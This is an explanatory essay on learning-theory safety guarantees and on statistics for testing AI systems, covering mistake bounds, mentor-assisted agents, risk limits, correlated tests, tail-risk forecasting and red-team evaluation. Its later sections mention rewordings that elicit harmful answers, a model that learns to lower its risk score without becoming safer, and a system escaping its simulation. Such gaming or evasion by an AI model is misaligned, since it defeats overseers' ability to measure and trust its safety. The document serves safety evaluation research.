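Some guarantees in learning theory need no assumption about where the inputs come from. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studied a learner that receives an input, predicts yes or no, and then finds out whether it was right. A *mistake bound* is a limit on the total number of errors the learner can make on any sequence of inputs, however long, even if an adversary chooses them.

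Suppose the right answers follow one of 1,024 candidate rules. In each round, the *halving algorithm* gives the answer that most of the remaining rules give, then deletes every rule that was wrong. Each mistake deletes at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes, however many rounds it runs. Some sets of rules allow an even lower limit. The lowest limit that any learner can guarantee for a set of rules is called its *Littlestone dimension*.

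A mistake bound limits the number of failures but not the chance of at least one, which can be 100%. It also doesn't limit when the failures happen. As Littlestone notes, an adversary can repeat one familiar input as often as it likes and then switch to inputs that the learner can't yet judge. Even after a million correct answers, the chance of failure in the next round can be 100%.

The bound also does not limit how much harm a mistake can do. Suppose a bank knows that a thief controls exactly one of its 10,000 accounts. A filter that approves every payment until one turns out to be fraudulent, then blocks the account that made it, has a mistake bound of 1. Over 10,000 payments, its error rate is at most 1 in 10,000. But the thief can leave the account unused until the bank raises its payment limits, then bankrupt the bank by stealing all of its reserves in a single transfer, which is still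 only one mistake.

Littlestone's learner gets feedback on each answer before the next round begins, but copies of the filter may not. If the bank runs a copy at each of 1,000 branches and updates them only at night, the thief can send a payment through every branch on the same morning. Each copy makes one mistake, and the bank loses 1,000 payments.

If a learner with a mistake bound of M gets feedback only once every k rounds, it can make up to M × k mistakes. With M at 10 and k at 1,000, it can make 10,000 mistakes, which is one in every round of the running example. A mistake bound therefore depends on fast feedback, just as Christiano's argument depends on fast retraining.

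### Learners that abstain

When mistakes are serious, it may be better for a learner to abstain than to guess. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) let the learner answer "I don't know" a limited number of times, and each time it then gets information about the right answer. The chance that a run contains even one inaccurate answer must stay below a chosen level, even if an adversary chooses the inputs.

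The simplest such learner keeps every rule that fits the evidence so far and answers only when all of them agree. Each time it abstains, it can delete at least one rule. In an example from Li and colleagues, one of a bar's regulars starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second regular is present to keep the peace. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. This learner may abstain up to 89 times while identifying the pair, but it never makes a wrong prediction. The halving algorithm never abstains and makes at most six wrong predictions.

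Avoiding every mistake can require a very large number of abstentions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give an example like that of the bank in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*. The filter that approves everything makes only one mistake, but a filter that may never be wrong might have to abstain on 9,999 accounts before it identified the thief's. They also calculated how much allowing a few mistakes reduces the number of abstentions. The table applies their results to any set of 10,000 rules.

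| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions that are always enough |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 |
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 40 |
| 13 | 0 |

Permitting one mistake cuts the number of abstentions by a factor of 50, which is very worthwhile if mistakes do little harm. If any mistake could be fatal, only the first row is useful.

These guarantees assume that the correct rule is among the candidates. If all the candidates have the same flaw, they can agree on a wrong answer, and a learner that abstains only when they disagree will then give that answer.

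### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

A cautious learner needs someone to ask for help, and with thousands of candidate rules it may ask too often to be useful. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines when an AI agent can avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, while needing less and less help.

In each round, the agent in Plaut and colleagues' model sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is 1 − h_t, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. Plaut and colleagues point out that this holds without assuming the rounds are independent.

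They measure the agent by its *regret*:

R_T = (the mentor's product of payoffs) − (the agent's product of payoffs).

The agent never sees the payoffs, just as people in reality find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent can learn only from the mentor, so it needs a way to apply the mentor's advice to new inputs. The model assumes that following advice given for a similar input x′ is nearly as safe as following advice for the actual input x, with a difference in payoff of at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.

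Even with this assumption, the task is impossible in general. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help goes to zero as T grows, then in some situations the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof spreads tiny risks over many unfamiliar situations. It uses a million rounds, each with a random number between 0 and 1 as its input, and divides that range into 25,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other has a chance of catastrophe that averages 1 in 100,000 across the section and reaches 1 in 50,000 in the middle. Advice about one section does not help in any other. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 24,000 sections unexplored, where it picks the risky action about half the time. It therefore takes an average risk of 1 in 100,000 about 480,000 times, so its chance of survival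 is e^(−4.8), or less than 1%.

The inputs in this example are random and independent, so the result doesn't depend on an adversary or a change in conditions. It holds even if the agent sees the full list of inputs in advance.

The task becomes possible if the mentor follows a rule from a known set that is simple enough to learn. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough. So is a finite *VC dimension*, a less demanding measure of simplicity, if the inputs also have some randomness, so that an adversary can't choose them exactly. Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret goes to zero as T grows, as does the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor a question.

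The algorithm combines the ideas behind mistake bounds and abstention. It tracks which rules have agreed with the mentor and usually follows one of the better ones, which limits the number of mistakes. If the input is too far from every case in which the mentor recommended the action the rule proposes, the agent asks for help, which limits how bad each mistake can be.

### Why total risk has to vanish

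Most theory of online learning aims only for the average loss per round to go to zero. That goal is far too weak for catastrophes. Suppose that in a run of T rounds, an agent's risk in each round is 1/√T. The risk per round is then 1% in a run of 10,000 rounds and 0.1% in a run of a million. The average falls tenfold, but the sum of the risks grows from 100 to 1,000, and the chance of survival, already negligible, becomes much smaller. The risk of the whole run goes to zero only if the average risk per round falls faster than 1/T.

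Plaut and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss earlier work by Barman and others, who had studied the geometric mean of the payoffs instead of their product. If an agent survives each of a million rounds with probability 99.9%, the geometric mean is 99.9%, but the product is practically zero.

The total risk is smaller for runs that are set up to be longer, even though the chance that a catastrophe has already happened can only grow within a single run. This is because the algorithm is given the run's length in advance and applies a stricter test of whether an input is familiar when the run is longer. An agent set up for a million rounds therefore asks more questions in total than one set up for 10,000, but in a smaller share of its rounds.

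The improvement can be very slow. Ignoring constant factors, the limit on regret is T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T, where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. With one dimension, the limit falls by a factor of about three between 10,000 rounds and a million. With ten dimensions, it rises until about 1.3 billion rounds. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it gives no useful limit on the risk for inputs as complicated as camera images.

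The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe during the run, the agent can have the same risk and still have zero regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a task if nobody can act as an almost perfectly safe mentor.

The theorem also assumes that the mentor answers every question immediately. It limits the number of questions over the whole run but not in any one hour. If a power cut or a flood makes every input unfamiliar at the same time, all the agents will ask for help together, much as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

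### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In the 2024 model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe, and it is always compared with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs. In practice, an agent must also do something useful, and its actions change what happens next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that collect rewards in a world where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent after a mistake.

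The 2025 paper illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. Trial and error can't solve this, because the first action permanently determines the rewards. Some earlier studies avoided the problem by judging an agent only on how well it did from the state it had reached. An agent in Hell succeeds by that standard, since no action there is better than any other. The 2025 paper instead starts the mentor and the agent from the same place and compares the total rewards each collects along its own path.

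Under much the same assumptions as before, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks a question goes to zero. The proof requires the total risk over all rounds to go to zero. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making an irreversible mistake during a run of T rounds, and each round's reward is between 0 and 1. The mistake can lose at most the reward from all T rounds, so the expected loss is at most about 0.01 per round. If only the average risk per round went to zero, the agent could still be certain to make an irreversible mistake eventually.

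Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use and that, when n is large, both the lost reward and the number of questions grow almost as fast as T. The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are. They argue, reasonably, that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But an adversary will look for the dangerous input that appears most familiar, and no existing detector of unfamiliar inputs is perfect.

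Two other proposals need no mentor during use but make further assumptions. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives a cautious algorithm for situations where a single action can cause an arbitrarily large loss. Its average regret goes to zero for any fixed distribution of inputs, which excludes distribution shift and adaptive adversaries. *Online Learning 2*, a post about an idea of Jessica Taylor's, lets the system make catastrophic choices during training, where they are only simulated or where people evaluate them without carrying them out. Developers can speed up training by concentrating on inputs they suspect are dangerous, but they need to know the distribution of ordinary inputs and have a roughly correct idea of which inputs are dangerous. According to the post, the method would not work if the system could escape from its simulation.

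### Limits per step and limits per run

*Reinforcement learning* trains an AI system by trial and error to earn rewards. Researchers often try to make it safer by using *constrained Markov decision processes*, in which the agent must maximise its reward while keeping safety costs within limits. A limit can apply to each step or to the whole run.

A per-step limit keeps the chance of failure in every step at or below p, whatever state the agent is in. The risk over T steps is then at most 1 − (1 − p)^T, by the theorem on conditional rates. To keep the risk over 10,000 steps below 1%, p has to be about 1 in a million.

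That figure depends on the length of a step. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so a risk limit of 1 in a million per decision allows a risk of up to 3.5% an hour. If an update lets the car decide twice as often and the limit stays the same, the permitted risk rises to 6.9% an hour, although the road is no more dangerous.

A whole-run limit avoids this problem and lets the agent take risks where they are most useful. Suppose an operation includes one cut with an unavoidable 0.5% risk, and the rest is practically safe. A surgical robot limited to 1% risk for the whole operation can go ahead, but one limited to 1 in a million per step has to refuse, even if the patient will die without surgery.

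A whole-run limit may not protect an agent that has already had bad luck. For example, a delivery robot might have a 1% chance of taking a wrong turn onto a motorway, where it is certain to crash, and be safe otherwise. It would meet a 1% limit for the whole run even though its risk after the wrong turn is 100%, because the limit applies only to the risk calculated at the start. A per-step limit that covered every state would rule out this robot, because some step on the motorway must carry a large risk.

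Many constrained problems limit an expected total, such as the expected number of failures, instead of the probability of failure. If the expected number of failures is at most 0.01, the chance of at least one failure is at most 1%, however the steps depend on one another. With 10,000 steps, this limit still permits a 1 in a million chance that every step fails. An operator worried about many failures at once therefore needs a separate limit on large totals.

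Whichever limit developers choose, the agent also has to stay within it while it is still learning. Recent algorithms by Liu and others (2021) and Stradi and others (2024) satisfy safety constraints that the agent doesn't know at the start. According to Plaut and colleagues, both rely on the strong assumptions that the agent begins with a policy that is safe by some margin, observes the safety costs, and periodically returns to its starting point.

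Those returns divide the agent's life into episodes, and the risk allowed in each episode compounds just as the risk allowed at each step does. If each episode is allowed a 1% risk of catastrophe, 100 episodes can carry a 63.4% risk. A developer who wants to keep the risk of an irreversible failure below 1% has to apply that limit to the entire working life of the system and all its copies combined.

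## What test records show when failures are linked

To limit total risk, engineers need to know the failure rate, which they usually estimate by testing. If 2 tests in 10,000 fail, the obvious estimate is 2 in 10,000. If no tests fail, the same arithmetic gives zero, which is rarely believable, so testers report the highest rate that could plausibly have produced no failures.

### The 3/n limit

Suppose that n tests are independent and each fails with probability p. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

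(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, and the limit is

p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.03%, three times the running example's rate of 1 in 10,000. Lowering the limit to that rate takes about 30,000 clean tests. At a rate of 0.03%, the next 10,000 rounds would have a 95% chance of at least one failure, so a clean record can't rule out a failure in an equally long period of use. Someone who considered all rates between 0 and 1 equally likely before the tests would afterwards put the chance of such a failure at about one half.

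The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. After 3,000 clean trips, the taxi company's limit is 1 in 1,000, which is also the failure rate its program would have with the bug. If the company initially thought there was a 10% chance that the program had the bug, that chance is now 0.5%, but if it initially thought the chance was 90%, it is now 31%.

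*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI safety tests. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100 has a 0.5% chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. At 1 in 1,000, the chance is 59%. Kaur concludes, correctly, that tests of this size are useful for finding common failures but not rare ones.

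Kaur also claims that, at a rate of 1%, a clean run on these prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true but misleading. The comparison is between a rate of 1%, which would mean about five failures, and 0.5%, which would mean two or three, so a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate.

### The effective number of tests

Testers often create many tests by varying a few scenarios, such as one road junction with different traffic and lighting. Variants of the same scenario tend to pass or fail together. If each scenario has m variants, and any two of them have correlation ρ, then, as with the correlated answers to Fermi questions, the n tests are worth only about

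n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones.

Suppose 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios with 100 variants each, and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 50.5, so the effective number of tests is about 198. If no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 1.5%. The table shows other designs with the same correlation.

| Scenarios | Variants of each | Total tests | Effective tests | 95% upper limit |
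|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,818 | 0.16% |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 3% |

With 100 scenarios, cutting the variants of each from 100 to 10 saves 9,000 tests and barely changes the limit. Extra variants help so little because, as *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) explains, observations from one cluster can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent ones. In that paper's data, which were people's votes on chatbot answers, clustering made practically no difference because few votes shared a prompt.

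Weak correlations matter when clusters are large. In the earlier example where 1 day in 100 is bad, the correlation between rounds on the same day is only about 0.01. But each day has 1,000 rounds, so 10,000 rounds over ten days give about as much information as 900 independent ones.

Kaur calls the effective number a heuristic, because it comes from a formula for variance and not from the probability of a clean record. For rare failures, though, we can justify the limit directly. Let K be the number of failures in one scenario. A standard inequality gives

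P(K ≥ 1) ≥ (average of K)² ÷ (average of K²) ≈ mp ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the scenarios are independent, multiplying their chances of passing gives a probability of at most about e^(−p × effective number) for a clean record, where p is the failure rate. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3 divided by the effective number. The limit is nearly exact if a few scenarios are weak and half the variants of each weak scenario fail. In that case, a clean record shows that at most about 3% of scenarios are weak, so at most about 1.5% of tests would fail.

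Kaur prefers a model in which each scenario has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. That model gives a limit of about 0.6% with the same correlation of 0.5. The limit is lower because the beta distribution includes many scenarios with small failure rates, and 100 variants would probably have exposed some of them. Testers who don't know how their scenarios fail should use the higher figure.

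Testers also need to know ρ, the correlation between failures in the same scenario, but they can't estimate it from a record with no failures. An earlier version of the system may give a rough value. Otherwise, it is safest to assume that ρ is 1 and count scenarios instead of tests. With 100 scenarios and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then 3%.

Common methods for clustered AI evaluations don't work on a clean record. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error that includes the covariance between questions in the same cluster, so a perfectly correlated cluster counts as one observation. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters for the same reason. Both methods work if there are enough clusters and some failures, but with no failures every score is the same, so both put the uncertainty at zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025)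 found that the usual intervals also fail for small clustered tests. Of the methods it compared, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

Published results often leave out the information needed for any correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not publish the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that lead to a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is what users experience.

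### Limits of testing for very high reliability

Some systems need failure rates far lower than tests can show. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for airliners, and less than one per trillion hours for a processor that controls urban trains. By the 3/n limit, the airliner figure requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still take about 340 years, and longer if their failures were linked.

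The requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini note that one failure per billion hours gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. That implies about 100 million flight hours in total. Even if the fleet flew all those hours without such a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would still be 30 times the required rate.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later repair improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a command and control system in which reaching an average time between failures of 289 took a total running time 22 times that long. Reaching 1,054 took about 70 times that long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

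A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only apparent way to become confident in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. They also warn that test cases have to represent actual use, and that nobody knew how to infer a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. They conclude that combining tests with other evidence helps, but not enough to establish such low failure rates for complex software.

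### Conservative Bayesian methods

Engineers usually have other evidence, such as the record of similar programs or a formal analysis of the code. Bayesian methods can combine it with test results, but they need a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the tests. Because nobody can justify every detail of a prior, *conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a few beliefs about the failure rate and assumes the worst distribution that fits them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) uses this approach to find the lowest probability that software will run without failure in the future.

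For example, suppose engineers are 90% confident that a program is perfectly safe and have no opinion on how the other 10% is distributed across possible failure rates. After 10,000 clean tests, the risk is greatest if they assigned all of that 10% to a failure rate of about 1 in 14,000. The tests would probably have exposed a much higher rate, and a much lower one would rarely cause a failure. The worst-case chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 rounds is then 2.6%. After 100,000 clean tests, that worst-case chance is 0.4%. If the engineers had started with only 50% confidence, it would be 17% after 10,000 clean tests.

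Salako and Muhammad model failures as a *Bernoulli process*, in which the tests and the future rounds all fail independently at one fixed rate. Their method therefore allows the rate to be unknown but assumes it doesn't change. If conditions in use differ from those in testing, the actual worst case may be worse than the one the method calculates.

Salako and Zhao extend the approach to correlated tests in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). They warn that ignoring even slight correlation can, in the worst case, make claims dangerously optimistic. In the example with 90% confidence, if all 10,000 tests always passed or failed together, they would give only as much evidence as one test. The worst-case risk over 10,000 unlinked rounds would then be almost 10%, about the same as with no tests.

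### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

A test can also show how close a system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to predict failures in deployments much larger than the tests. A language model can reply differently each time it gets the same query, so each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison.

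Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They fit a straight line relating the ten highest test scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, then extend the line to rarer queries.

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10^(−8) and the highest is 10^(−4). The exponent halves from the 1-in-100 query to the 1-in-1,000 query. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst of 10,000 queries will have an elicitation probability of about 1%, and the worst of 100,000 will have about 10%. A tester who drew only one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

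The method can also forecast the chance of at least one bad reply when each of n queries gets a single reply:

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

This is the formula for independent rounds with unequal rates. It can give a high risk even if no single query is likely to produce the behaviour.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

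Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller test that counted actual replies containing a key piece of information, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

All these results depend on the assumptions that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can fail even when the distribution is the same. If 1 query in 10,000 belongs to some especially dangerous type, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none, in which case the fitted line describes only the ordinary queries. A deployment of 100,000 queries will include about ten of the dangerous type.

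Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, treating a reply as unwanted if it started with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. This is a serious warning, but it counts as fewer than eleven independent failures because the models came from only two families and the prompts from one dataset. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst cases are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. They acknowledge that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

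Measuring elicitation probabilities more accurately can remove one source of error. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample replies from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and weight each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original model. They also found that one harmless-looking rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from 1 in 5,000 to 45%.

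Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but almost all of those queries were rewordings of requests that also appeared in the test set. They wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and divided the rewordings at random between the test and deployment sets. This overlap made forecasting easier than it would have been for new requests.

### Random, stress and adversarial tests

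Testers who draw cases at random from real use can estimate the average failure rate, p. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to do this before releasing a language model. Developers take recent conversations with an existing model and have the new model write the next reply. They use these replies to estimate how often the new model will misbehave, and can check the estimate after release. The old conversations can't include things that users will try only with the new model.

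Benchmarks are a poor substitute for a random sample. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to ordinary user queries. Even a good random sample gives only an average failure rate. It does not put a limit on every conditional rate, so it does not protect against unfavourable histories or chosen inputs.

Stress tests measure the failure rate in one chosen condition. In the icy city, 10,000 random trips include only about 100 on ice. If engineers instead ran 3,000 icy trips without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate on ice would be 1 in 1,000. Since 1 trip in 100 is icy, ice could then add at most 1 in 100,000 to the average rate. Showing the same thing with random trips would take 300,000 trips without a failure. If half of all trips later became icy, the engineers could calculate, without new tests,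 that ice adds at most 1 in 2,000.

Stress tests cover only the conditions engineers think of, and the average failure rate also depends on how common each condition is. Testing many conditions makes it more likely that at least one upper limit on a failure rate is wrong. For 95% confidence that 20 limits all hold, each has to be about 6/n instead of 3/n, where n is the number of failure-free tests in each condition.

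Adversarial testers, often called red teams, look for inputs that cause failures. One success can prove that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how rare failures are while searching for them. They start with random prompts, keep the ones with the worst results, generate similar prompts that do at least as badly, and repeat. If three stages each keep the worst 10%, about 1 in 1,000 prompts from the starting distribution would reach the final threshold. But that distribution is artificial, and the researchers warn against treating the results as failure rates in real use.

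A search that finds no failures does not limit how often an adversary could make the system fail. Suppose 1 of 10 million possible inputs always causes a failure. A red team that tries 10,000 different inputs at random has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing. The 3/n limit would then put the failure rate at no more than 0.03%, but an attacker who knows the bad input can make the system fail every time.

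A failed search for a weakness can be evidence of safety if we know how good the searchers are. Kaur recommends testing the red team on a model known to have the weakness. Suppose the team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the team instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign divides the odds by only 1.5. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. The result applies only to the methods the team used, and an attacker with more time or a new technique may still succeed.
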